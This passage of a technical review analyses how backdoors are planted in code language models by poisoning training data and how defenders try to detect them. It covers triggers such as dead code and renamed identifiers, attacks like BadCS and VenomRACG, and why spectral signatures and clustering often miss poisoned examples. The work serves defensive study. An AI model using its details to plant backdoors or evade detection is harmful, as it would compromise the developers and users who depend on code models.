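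Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Embeddings*, extended this to CodeT5, using the vector at its end-of-sequence token. Their poisoned CodeT5 model had 63.10% accuracy, compared with 63.95% for the clean one, and a 98.12% attack success rate. With six types of trigger, they saw about six groups in both CodeT5 and a new CodeBERT run.

The five groups seem to conflict with the single cluster found in CodeBERT's upper layers. The groups probably lie close together compared with the distances between ordinary functions, so k-means gives them one centre, while t-SNE, which emphasises near neighbours, separates them. t-SNE does not preserve the distances between groups, so the plots cannot be used to confirm this. If the groups are far apart, detection is harder, because an attacker who splits a 5% budget evenly over five types of trigger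 would create five groups of 1%, each adding much less variance than one group of 5%.

### No useful signal in the weights

A defender who downloads a trained model may have no training data to cluster, so a sign of poisoning in the weights would be valuable. Hussain and colleagues looked for one in several places and found nothing a defender could use.

The distributions of CodeBERT's attention weights and biases were almost the same in the clean and poisoned models. Comparing each fine-tuned weight with its value before fine-tuning revealed slight differences. In CodeBERT's last encoder layer, the poisoned model had moved a little further from the pretrained weights than the clean model had, but in CodeT5's last encoder and decoder layers, the poisoned model had stayed closer to them. A detection rule based on this difference in one model would therefore give the wrong answer for the other.

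They also tried undoing part of CodeBERT's fine-tuning by resetting each attention weight to its pretrained value if the ratio of the fine-tuned value to the pretrained one exceeded a threshold. Lower thresholds reset more weights.

| Threshold | Attack success, poisoned model | Accuracy, poisoned model | Accuracy, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reset | 99.2% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| 1.1 | 98.5% | 61.6% | 62.8% |
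| 1.01 | 85.1% | 60.0% | 58.1% |
| 1.001 | 82.8% | 60.1% | 57.2% |

Attack success fell by about 16 points and accuracy by about 2, and the researchers concluded that the test gives no sign of a backdoor. A sharp fall in attack success with steady accuracy would have suggested that the backdoor sits in a separable set of weights, but the attack still worked more than four times in five. The test is also weaker than it looks because the rule, taken literally, resets only attention-layer weights that grew in size, since a weight that shrank has a ratio below 1.

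Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, tested a method that had worked on image classifiers. In those models, the final-layer weights for the attacker's chosen class are shifted to the right of the other classes' weights, a pattern known as a trojan signature. The researchers plotted the same weights for poisoned versions of nine pretrained models (CodeBERT, PLBART, three sizes of CodeT5 and four variants of CodeT5+) trained on defect detection and clone detection, the task of deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. No model showed the shift, although attack success on clone detection was above 97% in all nine.

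To make a signature more likely, they froze the pretrained weights of four models and trained only the classifier layer on the poisoned defect data, so that any backdoor had to be stored there. Renaming triggers still worked 61% to 74% of the time, and the weights of the two classes still overlapped. (Dead-code triggers hardly took hold under this restriction, with success between 10% and 25%.)

The researchers offer two explanations. One is that large models spread a backdoor over many more weights than small image models do. The other is that code triggers are subtler than image filters and require only small changes. The frozen models are evidence against the first explanation, because their backdoor could occupy only one layer. The second fits better because a frozen encoder already represents variable names, so the classifier may need only a small adjustment to respond to a particular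 set of them.

### What a finer clustering would need

Using more clusters addresses the main weakness of the two-cluster split. In the invented example from earlier, with 5% of programs poisoned, plain k-means with two clusters split the programs by length. With three clusters, the best arrangement splits the clean programs by length and puts the poisoned ones in their own cluster. This reduces the average squared distance by about 2.4, compared with 1.6 for splitting length into three parts. Real code varies in many more directions, so k-means needs more clusters to separate the poisoned group.

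The number of clusters needed depends on the poisoning rate. With 50 clusters, the average cluster holds 2% of the data. If an attacker has poisoned 0.5%, a cluster of that size would be at least three quarters clean even if it held all the poisoned functions. The defender would need about 200 clusters for the average cluster to be the same size as the poisoned set, and splitting the data so finely risks dividing the poisoned functions among several clusters. Hussain and colleagues could choose 50 by checking where the triggered functions went, which a defender cannot do.

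Some clustering methods determine the number of clusters from the data. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) compresses the representations with UMAP, a nonlinear method related to t-SNE, and then runs DBSCAN, which treats dense regions as clusters. It then uses each cluster's average representation to decide whether the cluster is poisoned. With UMAP, poisoned examples separated well in every layer, while with PCA the separation depended on the layer. Chen and colleagues had tried DBSCAN in 2018 and preferred k-means for speed and accuracy, but their poisoned groups were large.

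Density-based clustering may still miss small groups of poisoned examples. CUBE, a defense for text classifiers, clusters all the training data and removes the outliers. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) tested it on film-review sentences with 0.3% or 3% of the data poisoned, depending on the attack setting. CUBE reduced the success rate of the paper's strongest attack only from 95.6% to 92.2%. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) found that results on code generators varied widely with the choice of dimensionality reduction and clustering method.

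Identifying the poisoned cluster is harder than forming it. Cluster size doesn't help when every cluster is small. Exclusionary reclassification, the most reliable of the original tests, requires training a model without the suspect cluster. Sun and colleagues needed 33 minutes to train CodeBERT on Devign, so testing 50 clusters one by one would take about 27 hours. On their repair data, where one run took more than 24 hours, it would take about 50 days. Holding out ten clusters at a time would reduce this to five runs, but the results for each cluster would be noisy because the model classifies only 63% of Devign functions correctly.

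Hussain and colleagues' layer result suggests a test that takes less work and that nobody has tried on code models. A defender could look for functions that cluster together in the upper layers but are scattered in the lower ones, or that were scattered before fine-tuning. Poisoned functions fit that description, but clean functions with the same label may fit it too, since fine-tuning is meant to bring them together. The test might therefore flag a lot of clean code.

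Static targets are easier to detect from the outputs. All 15,000 poisoned functions in the summarization data of Yang and colleagues have the same eleven-word description, so a defender could find them by counting repeated summaries, without training a model. Clustering is worth the extra computation mainly for dynamic targets, where no output repeats often enough to look strange, but neither the AFRAIDOOR experiments nor the studies by Hussain and colleagues included dynamic targets.

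A defender with labelled examples of poisoned code could train a classifier instead of clustering. Ghannoum and Ghafari (2025), in *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models*, did this with embeddings from three existing models, including CodeBERT, and reached 93.5% accuracy. When they left one type of attack out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy averaged 85.6% but fell to 60.9% for the attack that differed most from the rest. Their poisoned examples were programs rewritten to fool a model, and the embeddings did not come from a model trained on the suspect data. Their classifier therefore recognises unusual names and statements rather than the trace that a learned backdoor leaves in a model's upper layers.

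## Retuning spectral signatures: the 2026 re-evaluation

A defender using spectral signatures also has to choose how many singular vectors to score with, which model to take the representations from, and how much data to discard. Most studies of code models copied these settings from earlier work. Le and colleagues, who first posted their study in October 2025 and revised it in 2026, varied all three and retrained a model after each cleaning to see whether the backdoor survived. The usual settings often left the backdoor in place when other settings would have removed it. The study's results also conflict with those of Yang and colleagues on which triggers survive the defense.

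### Nine attacks and 28 defenses

The task was summarizing Python functions from CodeSearchNet, and the backdoor's target output was a fixed sentence about loading from disk. The attacks combined three triggers (fixed, grammatical and AFRAIDOOR's adaptive renaming) with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

Le and colleagues ran the detector against each attack with k set to 1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 or 50, using representations from CodeBERT or CodeT5 and discarding 10% or 15% of the data. These combinations gave 28 defenses, or 252 settings across all the attacks. The runs took 1,260 hours on A100 GPUs, or five hours per setting.

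The re-evaluation compared the best of the 28 defenses with the "used" configuration, which follows Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi in setting k = 10 and removing a fraction of the training data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. That fraction is 15% at a 10% poisoning rate, 7.5% at 5%, and 1.5% at 1%. The last two values are not among the removal fractions tested.

It is therefore unclear how much data the default runs discarded at the lower poisoning rates. In three of the nine attacks, the default and the best defense have the same attack success and BLEU changes to two decimals, so they are probably the same run. In that case, the default discarded 10% or 15% of the data even when only 1% was poisoned, far more than the usual rule allows. Alternatively, the researchers may have run the default separately and counted it among the candidates for best defense.

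### Default settings against the best ones

The table gives the attack success rate under defense (ASR-D) in percent.

| Trigger | ε | Default | Best of the settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25 | 28.07 |
| Fixed | 10% | 100 | 42.11 |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100 | 4.29 |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100 | 99.02 |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0 | 0 |
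| Adaptive | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 10% | 38.95 | 13.68 |

Le and colleagues conclude that the default was suboptimal in six of the nine attacks, and that better settings cut ASR-D by 41.67 points on average. One of the six is the adaptive trigger at 1%, where both settings reach 0% ASR-D and differ only in BLEU. The average cut over the other five is 50 points. For the grammatical trigger at 10%, ASR-D improves by only one point and the backdoor remains intact. Retuning substantially lowered ASR-D in the other four attacks, and for the grammatical trigger at 5%, it nearly removed a backdoor that the default had left untouched.

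These are upper estimates of how much tuning can help a defender. The researchers found each best setting by testing retrained models on inputs with the real trigger, which a defender does not have. The lowest of 28 results also tends to look better than it would on a second run, because some come out low by chance.

### How many test inputs lie behind the percentages

The test counts appear to have been small, because the reported percentages match fractions with small denominators. The value 28.07% matches 16 out of 57, 98.25% matches 56 out of 57, and 42.11% matches 24 out of 57. Similarly, 4.29% matches 3 out of 70, 99.02% matches 101 out of 102, and the two figures for the adaptive trigger at 10% match 13 and 37 out of 95. I inferred these counts from rounded percentages, and multiples of them would fit as well.

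The inferred counts are plausible because they grow with the poisoning rate. In a preliminary experiment, Le and colleagues poisoned the test data at the same rate as the training data. A test set of about a thousand functions would then contain about 50 triggered inputs at 5% and about 100 at 10%, close to the inferred counts.

Small counts cannot explain the largest differences, since 3 out of 70 and 70 out of 70 cannot plausibly come from equally backdoored models. They matter more at 1%, where a test set of that size would contain only about ten triggered inputs. If a backdoor still worked on 20% of triggered inputs, all ten tests would miss it about one time in ten. The zeros at 1% are therefore good evidence that the defense weakened the backdoor, but weaker evidence that the defense removed it.

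### What each setting contributed

The number of singular vectors had a large effect at a 1% poisoning rate and little effect at higher rates. Each cell gives the average ASR-D over all triggers, representations and removal fractions, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Poisoning rate | k = 1, 2 or 3 | k = 10, 15, 20 or 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.80 ± 3.24 | 10.80 ± 6.78 |
| 5% | 75.86 ± 11.70 | 82.23 ± 10.38 |
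| 10% | 90.14 ± 7.86 | 91.65 ± 6.35 |

The result at 1% fits the earlier variance argument, because a score built from three vectors misses a trigger direction that ranks below several natural ones in variance.

Le and colleagues recommend a high k against low poisoning rates and a low k against high ones. The table supports only the first recommendation. At 5% and 10%, low k is better by 6.4 and 1.5 points, but these differences are well within the confidence intervals, and most settings fail whatever k is. The default of k = 10 is already in the high group, so retuning gained nothing at 1%.

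Discarding more data lowered ASR-D on average, from 78.44% when the defender removed 10% of the data to 67.29% when the defender removed 15%. The paper's text gives the reduction as 24.45%, but these figures differ by 11.15 points, a relative reduction of 14%. The extra removal lowered BLEU by only 0.24 points. Removing 10% of the data is especially weak against a 10% poisoning rate, because it can remove all the poison only if every discarded function is poisoned.

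The evidence on representations is harder to interpret. CodeBERT gave a lower average ASR-D than CodeT5 on fixed triggers (95.61% against 100%) and grammatical triggers (86.25% against 99.64%), but a higher one on adaptive triggers (81.80% against 71.11%). These six averages have a mean of about 89%, while the averages for removal fractions have a mean of about 73%. The two means would be equal if both sets covered all 252 settings, so the comparison of representations must cover only some of those settings.

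The comparison between CodeBERT and CodeT5 may also reflect more than their representations. BLEU after cleaning averaged 17.7 to 17.8 with CodeBERT and 18.8 with CodeT5, whatever the trigger. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the same two models scored 17.50 and 18.61 when trained on clean data. Discarding a somewhat different set of functions is unlikely to produce the same gap, so the 2026 researchers probably retrained CodeBERT in one case and CodeT5 in the other. A higher ASR-D for CodeT5 could then mean that CodeT5 learns a backdoor from fewer leftover examples, rather than that its representations expose less poison.

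### A test on Qwen2.5-Coder

Le and colleagues also tried the defense on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a code language model with 1.5 billion parameters and no separate encoder. They poisoned 1% of the data and compared k = 10 with k = 50. The negative predictive value (NPV) in the last column is the share of kept examples that are clean.

| Trigger | k | ASR-D | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 | 100% | 99.9076% |
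| Fixed | 50 | 100% | 99.9176% |
| Grammatical | 10 | 100% | 99.9568% |
| Grammatical | 50 | 50% | 99.9568% |
| Adaptive | 10 | 25% | 99.9555% |
| Adaptive | 50 | 12.5% | 99.9557% |

They describe this as a significant improvement on grammatical and adaptive triggers, but the evidence is weak. All the success rates are multiples of one eighth, which again suggests about ten triggered inputs or fewer. If so, the change from 25% to 12.5% is a difference of one test input.

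The NPV column gives another reason for doubt. For grammatical triggers, NPV is the same at both values of k, so the two cleaned datasets contain almost the same share of poison. For adaptive triggers, it differs by 0.0002 points, which is less than one function in a training set of 300,000. Raising k did not noticeably change how many poisoned functions remained, though it may have changed which ones. The retrained models also differ in BLEU for reasons with no obvious connection to k, scoring about 13 after the fixed and grammatical attacks and 25 to 27 after the adaptive one.

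The result for fixed triggers is more informative. The NPV was about 99.91%, which at this poisoning rate means that the detector caught more than 90% of the poisoned samples, but the backdoor still worked on every triggered input tested.

### Whether NPV predicts better than recall

Measuring ASR-D requires retraining for every setting, so Le and colleagues looked for a measure that takes less compute and ranks settings in the same order. They compared three candidates using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures give the same order and near 0 when their orders are unrelated. Across all settings, the correlation with defensive success (1 − ASR-D) was 0.761 for NPV, 0.311 for recall and 0.169 for a measure they call the false positive rate. They recommend using NPV instead of recall.

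NPV follows from recall by simple arithmetic. Suppose a training set has N functions, a share ε of them poisoned, and the detector discards a share r. It misses ε(1 − recall)N poisoned functions and keeps (1 − r)N functions in total. The clean share of what it keeps is therefore

NPV = 1 − ε(1 − recall)/(1 − r)

If ε and r are fixed, NPV rises exactly when recall rises, so the two measures rank all settings in the same order and have identical rank correlations with ASR-D. NPV can have a stronger correlation than recall only when the comparison mixes different poisoning rates or removal fractions.

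NPV is better than recall for comparing results across poisoning rates. At a removal fraction of 10%, a detector with 90% recall on data with 1% poison leaves a poisoned share of 0.11%, while one with 95% recall on data with 10% poison leaves 0.56%. Recall ranks the second case higher although its remaining poisoned share is five times as large. This is a fair criticism of using recall to compare papers, and it agrees with the code2seq experiments, where the backdoor's survival depended on the number of poisoned functions left. But a defender has one dataset with one poisoning rate, so at a given removal fraction, NPV and recall rank the choices of k or representation identically.

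The reported gap is also puzzling within a single poisoning rate:

| Poisoning rate | Correlation, recall | Correlation, NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.863 | 0.871 |
| 5% | −0.045 | 0.569 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.568 |

Here only r varies, between 10% and 15%, so the factor 1/(1 − r) changes by about 6%. Recall and NPV can therefore rank two settings differently only if the settings' miss rates are almost equal, such as 20% and 21%. The near-tie at 1% fits the formula, but the gaps at 5% and 10% look far too large unless unusually many settings have nearly equal miss rates. The true share of poisoned functions may have differed between triggers, or the researchers may have calculated the two measures on different data. They do not discuss the discrepancy, and until somebody explains it, the overall figure of 0.761 is weak support for preferring NPV.

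The re-evaluation defines the false positive rate as the share of flagged examples that are clean, rather than the usual share of clean examples that are flagged. This rate equals 1 − ε·recall/r, so it too depends only on recall once ε and r are fixed. At a 1% poisoning rate with 10% of the data discarded, it is 90% even for a perfect detector. We can therefore infer little about false positives in the ordinary sense from its weak correlation with ASR-D.

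A high NPV does not make a dataset safe either. At a 5% poisoning rate and a removal fraction of 15%, the best settings had these results:

| Trigger | NPV | Recall implied by the formula | ASR-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 99.67% | 94% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 99.69% | 95% | 4.29% |
| Fixed | 99.83% | 97% | 28.07% |

The model trained on the cleanest dataset was the most backdoored. Le and colleagues take this to mean that adaptive triggers need more leftover poisoned examples to work, which is plausible because the model has to learn a looser pattern. The safe level depends on the model as well as the trigger, since the fixed trigger worked every time on Qwen2.5-Coder at 99.9%.

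*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (Wang et al., ASE) provides a more extreme case. Twenty poisoned functions among 300,000 are enough for a working backdoor, yet that dataset has an NPV of 99.993% before any cleaning. Whether a backdoor works also depends on training choices, which no measure of how clean the data is can capture. With 5 poisoned functions among 10,000, the fixed trigger worked on CodeT5 more than 30% of the time at a batch size of 1 (the model updates its weights after every example) and never at larger batch sizes.

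Calculating recall or NPV also requires knowing which examples are poisoned. Researchers can use these metrics to save computing time in experiments with planted poison, but a defender with a suspect dataset cannot calculate them.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies attacked Python summarization at a 5% poisoning rate with the same three kinds of trigger, and reported opposite results.

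| | Yang and colleagues | Le and colleagues, default |
|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | 1, 2 or 3 | 10 |
| Data discarded | 5% or 7.5% | 7.5% by the rule; 10% or 15% in the settings tried |
| Representation | CodeBERT | CodeBERT or CodeT5 |
| ASR-D, fixed trigger | about 8% | 98.25% |
| ASR-D, grammatical trigger | 8% to 11% | 100% |
| ASR-D, adaptive trigger | 91% to 96% | 0% |

For dead-code triggers, the different definitions of ASR-D probably explain the conflict. Yang and colleagues also screen the test inputs, so their ASR-D is m × s, where m is the share of triggered inputs that the detector misses and s is the share of those missed inputs for which the retrained model outputs the target. Le and colleagues divide by the poisoned inputs that "remain", so their ASR-D is s. Their denominator is 57 for two different detector settings, which suggests that they may not have filtered test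 inputs, since two settings would rarely leave the same number. In that case too, they measured only the retrained model.

Yang and colleagues tested the detector at several poisoning rates and reported the share of poisoned examples it caught at 5%. For a rough check, the share it missed can serve as m.

| Task | Trigger | Missed by the detector | ASR-D, range over three models |
|---|---|---|---|
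| Code summarization | Fixed | 8.70% | 8.13% to 8.28% |
| Code summarization | Grammatical | 11.00% | 8.15% to 10.61% |
| Method name prediction | Fixed | 12.76% | 12.62% to 12.76% |
| Method name prediction | Grammatical | 13.20% | 14.25% to 14.49% |

The two columns nearly match, so s must be close to 100% in most cases. (In the last row, ASR-D exceeds the share missed. That is impossible if they refer to the same inputs, so the miss rate on the test inputs must have been slightly different.) The high s supports the earlier inference that input screening, rather than cleaning, stopped most of these attacks. Le and colleagues' default results show directly that dead-code backdoors survive cleaning, so the two studies largely agree about dead code.

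The definitions cannot explain the difference in the adaptive results. Since m is at most 1, m × s can never exceed s, so the definition used by Le and colleagues should give a number at least as high for any given model and detector. Yet they report 0% where Yang and colleagues report more than 90%. The results differ because the detectors caught about 94% of the poison at the best setting in Le and colleagues' study, but between 1% and 15% in Yang and colleagues' study, depending on k and the removal fraction.

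The removal fraction is one possible explanation. With a single singular vector, many renamed functions in the data of Yang and colleagues scored just below the cut-off, so discarding 15% would remove more of them. Reaching 94% recall, however, would require more than half of the 22,500 functions between the 7.5% and 15% cut-offs to be poisoned, compared with about 28% of the 7,500 ranked just above them. With two or three vectors, recall at 7.5% stayed below 3%, and those results give no reason to expect a sudden rise at larger fractions.

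The difference in k might also matter. Yang and colleagues found that using more vectors made the adaptive trigger harder to detect on summarization, but they tested at most three. If renaming shows up mainly along the fourth to tenth directions, using k = 10 would detect it. The averages at 5% show no advantage for high k, but they pool all three triggers and could hide an advantage for adaptive triggers alone.

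The representation is a weaker candidate. CodeT5 did somewhat better than CodeBERT on adaptive triggers, but the comparison has the problems described above. The definition of the default does not specify a representation model, so the 0% may come from either model.

The attacks also differed. The adaptive trigger worked on 100% of inputs in Le and colleagues' undefended models and on 94% to 99% in the AFRAIDOOR experiments, and the target sentences differ slightly. If the two teams generated the variable names differently, one set of poisoned functions could be easier to find.

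The published results cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the full results of the experiments might. The 252 settings include CodeBERT with k = 1, 2 and 3 against adaptive triggers at 5%. These differ from the settings of Yang and colleagues mainly because they discard more data. High recall in these settings would point to the removal fraction as the explanation, while low recall would point to k or the representation. The paper reports only best, default and average results, but its replication package is public.

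### Guessing the poisoning rate

Because the best settings depend on the poisoning rate, Le and colleagues propose a way to estimate it. A defender measures the trained model's BLEU on local test data and compares it with published scores for the same model. A much higher score suggests a high poisoning rate, and no clear difference suggests a low one.

The method works for a simple reason. A backdoored model reproduces the target sentence exactly on a triggered test function, and if the test reference is the same sentence, that function scores 100. With a share ε of the test set poisoned and an ordinary score b, the average should be about (1 − ε)b + 100ε. For the clean model's score of 17.69, the prediction is close to what the researchers measured:

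| Poisoning rate | Predicted BLEU | Measured (fixed, grammatical, adaptive) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.5 | 19.50, 17.40, 19.30 |
| 5% | 21.8 | 21.64, 21.11, 21.95 |
| 10% | 25.9 | 26.08, 26.40, 25.56 |

The rise in BLEU therefore reflects poison in the test set. A defender can use it to learn about the training set only if both sets come from the same contaminated source, as when a developer scrapes one dataset and splits it. On clean test functions, the poisoned models showed no consistent change in BLEU. A developer who scraped a new dataset would also have to compare its score with one published for different data, and the difference in data alone could change BLEU by several points.

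Even with a contaminated test set, the method cannot identify low poisoning rates. The expected gain at 1% is 0.8 points, but the poisoned models' scores on clean data varied by more than that, from 16.5 for the grammatical trigger at 1% to 18.69 for the fixed one. A defender could tell a 10% rate from 1%, but not 1% from zero. The signal also depends on a static target and would be much weaker with a dynamic one. Counting repeated summaries is an easier way to find a static target.

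A defender may not need the estimate to choose k. If the true rate is 5% or 10%, a high k is worse than a low k by an average of 6.4 or 1.5 points of ASR-D, respectively, and those differences may be noise. If the true rate is 1%, a low k is worse by 87 points. A high k is therefore the better choice when the rate is uncertain, at least within the range that Le and colleagues tested.

There is little evidence below that range. Wang and colleagues followed the 1.5ε rule, so their detector discarded only 12 of 10,000 functions in one test and 30 of 300,000 in another. It caught none of the 8 poisoned functions in the first or the 20 in the second. Discarding 15% of the larger set would give the detector far more chances to catch poisoned functions, but 45,000 functions chosen at random would include only about 3 of the 20.

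## The two detectors on code search and code generation

Researchers have also tested both detectors on models that rank code for a search query and on models that write a program from a description. The detectors often did no better than chance, for reasons that differ between settings. A search model has no labels to group its training examples by. One attack on code generation uses no trigger, so the poisoned inputs look exactly like clean ones. A newer kind of trigger is ordinary code written in an unusual style.

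Recall in these experiments is hard to interpret without the false positive rate, the share of clean examples that the detector flags. A detector that flags examples at random has a false positive rate about equal to its recall, so a recall of 30% is useful if the false positive rate is 2% but no better than chance if it is 30%.

### How a backdoor in a search model works

A neural code search model has two encoders, one for queries and one for code. It ranks snippets by how similar their vectors are to the query's vector. The training data consists of functions paired with their descriptions, which stand in for queries. For a batch of pairs (qᵢ, cᵢ) and a similarity function s, training minimises

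L = −Σᵢ log( exp s(qᵢ, cᵢ) / Σₖ exp s(qᵢ, cₖ) )

so it pulls each description towards its own function and pushes it away from all the others.

A backdoor in code search combines a keyword in the query, such as "file", which papers on code search call the "target", with a trigger in the code. The attacker publishes vulnerable code that contains the trigger and wants it to rank high whenever a user unknowingly activates the backdoor by searching with the keyword. To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to training functions whose descriptions contain the keyword. The descriptions can stay correct, so a poisoned pair of function and description need not be mislabelled.

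The loss also makes detection harder, because it trains a search model to distinguish every function from every other one. Two poisoned functions in the same batch count as wrong answers to each other's queries. Training should therefore spread the functions out and discourage the poisoned ones from clustering.

### Detection rates on code search

In *You See What I Want You to See*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used dead logging code as the trigger, in a fixed version and a grammar-based version. They tested one popular defense and found it "not yet effective".

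A year later, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, replaced the dead code with a short addition to a function or variable name, such as "rb". They chose additions that are common in code about the keyword and rare elsewhere. Their attack, BadCode, raised triggered snippets from about the middle of the ranking to the top 11% on average, while the fixed logging code raised them to the top 28%. With 5% to 12% of the data poisoned, they ran both detectors on CodeBERT and CodeT5:

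| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Settings where recall was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 5.3% to 8.5% | 7.1% to 9.7% | 4 of 16 |
| Activation clustering | 3.8% to 32.8% | 7.5% to 35.5% | 0 of 16 |

In all 16 settings, activation clustering flagged a larger share of the clean functions than of the poisoned ones. Most of the poisoned functions were evidently in the cluster it did not flag.

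A much stronger attack was almost as hard to detect as the attacks in this study, so weak attacks may not fully explain the poor detection. The study's attacks were weak by one measure, since BadCode lifted only 1.6% of triggered snippets into the top five on average.

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *BadCS*, argue that search models learn triggers poorly because they can match a description to its function by the words the two share. They therefore paired descriptions with unrelated functions, so that only the keyword and the trigger connected them. They also changed the training procedure to give poisoned pairs more weight, so the attacker must train the model and then distribute it. BadCS moved between 80.9% and 100% of triggered snippets from rank 500 into the top five, on four models and two programming languages, while ordinary poisoning moved at most 9.2%. For the two models without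 pretraining, the unrelated pairs alone moved at least 92.9%.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the best recall for spectral signatures was 28.85%, on GraphCodeBERT (a relative of CodeBERT that also uses a program's data flow) with a fixed trigger in Python. The false positive rate in that setting was 12.07%, so the detector flagged poisoned samples more often than clean ones. But recall was below the false positive rate in 13 of the 24 settings, and average recall was 15.3%, slightly above the roughly 13.6% of the data that the detector flagged. The published percentages match samples of 149 poisoned Python snippets and 109 Java ones, so some of the variation between settings is probably chance.

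Backdoor keyword identification, another defense in the same experiment, masks one token at a time and looks for tokens with a large effect on the snippet's vector. When the trigger was a renamed function, it caught 71% to 100% of the poisoned snippets, although the percentages match samples of only 14 and 10. This suggests that the renaming does change a snippet's vector, but it apparently did not shift enough snippets in a common direction for spectral signatures to find it. Backdoor keyword identification caught none of the dead-code triggers on the two pretrained models, presumably because masking one token left the rest of the dead code in place.

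### Whether the detectors read the wrong half

*MT4DP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains the poor results differently. It argues that the detectors were built for classifiers, where the backdoor is in a single input, and miss half of a search backdoor because they examine the code but not the query. This is right about the deployed model, where the backdoor works only when the query and the code are both present. It is less convincing for training data, where every poisoned function contains the trigger and a detector could in principle find it from the code. The query matters more against BadCS, which pairs code with descriptions that do not fit it. A defender could look for such mismatches, but not with a detector that reads only the code vectors.

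The 2025 experiments covered CodeBERT, CodeT5 and a recurrent model, with three kinds of trigger: dead code, renamed identifiers and constants rewritten as expressions. The best F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 5.8% for spectral signatures and 7.9% for activation clustering. With 10% of the snippets poisoned, as in these experiments, flagging every snippet would give an F1 of 18%.

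The two detectors may not be quite as bad as that comparison suggests, because the published figures are inconsistent. In one CodeT5 setting, spectral signatures has an accuracy of 97.5% but an F1 of 4.8%. On a set that is 10% poisoned, a detector that misses nearly all the poisoned examples cannot have an accuracy much above 90%. The poisoned share may have differed between runs.

MT4DP, the alternative they propose, replaces a common word in a query with a rare synonym or a mask and measures how much the ranking changes. A large change suggests that the word was activating a backdoor. The method's average F1 was still only 27.3%, but the results were more useful when the researchers totaled them by word. In one test where the attacker's keyword was "file", MT4DP flagged 63 of 100 queries containing "file" and at most 37 of 100 for any other common word. A defender can therefore use it to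 find the keyword, even though it can't reliably judge single queries. When the trigger was dead code, the researchers could then recover it by looking for repeated sequences in the results for that word. They couldn't do this for renaming attacks because the trigger names were too hard to distinguish from common identifiers.

### Backdoored retrievers

Search models now also serve as retrievers in retrieval-augmented code generation, where they find snippets related to a request in a knowledge base and add them to the prompt of the model that writes the program. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who publishes a backdoored retriever on a model-sharing site and gets a few vulnerable snippets into the knowledge base. The developer who downloads the retriever can inspect only the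 knowledge base.

The VenomRACG attack needs ten vulnerable snippets, less than 0.05% of the knowledge base. The backdoored CodeBERT retriever placed at least one of them in its top five results for 37% to 51% of the queries containing the keyword. When GPT-4o wrote code from those results, another language model judged its output vulnerable for 29% to 41% of these queries, compared with 17.6% without an attack.

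The researchers then ran both detectors on the knowledge base. They compared VenomRACG with two older attacks, the logging-code attack and BadCode, adding snippets for the older attacks until they succeeded about as often as VenomRACG. The ranges cover three keywords.

| Attack | Recall, activation clustering | Recall, spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 61% to 95% | 2% to 15% |
| BadCode | 72% to 82% | 4% to 6% |
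| VenomRACG | 55% to 75% | 0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that VenomRACG is harder to detect, but the table is weak evidence for that because the older attacks had more poisoned snippets for the detectors to find. If spectral signatures flagged the usual 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples, it flagged 15 of about 22,000 snippets for VenomRACG. Most detectors would miss all ten poisoned snippets at that setting.

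The activation clustering figures look far better than the 2023 ones, but Li and colleagues report no false positive rates. If the two clusters were about the same size, random assignment would give a recall of around 50%, not far below the figures for VenomRACG. The higher figures could also result from differences between the data sources. The vulnerable snippets came from ReposVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities, while the rest of the knowledge base came from CodeSearchNet, and the target code was typically short and simple. K-means might separate the two by origin even with a clean retriever. Running the detector with a clean retriever would have tested this.

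### Poisoned programs without a trigger

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster and colleagues studied how poisoning can teach a code completion model, which suggests the next piece of a program, to suggest insecure code. When they tested activation clustering, they gave the defender files from the attacker's poisoning set that contained the insecure suggestion. A real defender would not have these files.

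Improta studied targeted poisoning, which is not strictly a backdoor attack because the attacker adds no trigger to the input. Each training example pairs an English description of a task with a Python snippet. The attacker leaves the description unchanged and replaces secure code with insecure code that does the same job. The resulting model should write vulnerable code for tasks like the poisoned ones.

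She fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, a model that also learns from syntax trees, on data with 0% to 20% of the examples poisoned. The table gives the precision and recall of spectral signatures, in percent. Judging by the published figures, the detector flagged about 10% of the data each time, and the values for random choice are calculated from that share.

| Poisoned share | Random choice | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 |
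|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 / 10 | 5 / 10 | 14 / 28 | 7 / 8 |
| 10% | 10 / 10 | 5 / 5 | 21 / 21 | 8 / 8 |
| 15% | 15 / 10 | 7 / 5 | 42 / 25 | 9 / 6 |
| 20% | 20 / 10 | 3 / 2 | 50 / 25 | 25 / 12 |

Improta attributes the rising scores on CodeT5+ to the growing number of poisoned examples, which should be easier to separate from clean ones. But most of the rise is automatic, since even random selection has higher precision when more of the data is poisoned. Detection on CodeT5+ is two to three times as good as chance at every poisoning rate, while detection on AST-T5 is close to chance and on CodeBERT is below it. When 20% of the data is poisoned, a detector that flags 10% of the data can find at most half of the poisoned examples.

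Spectral signatures also flagged 10% of the examples in clean data because the method discards a fixed share. A defender therefore cannot use it to confirm that a dataset is clean.

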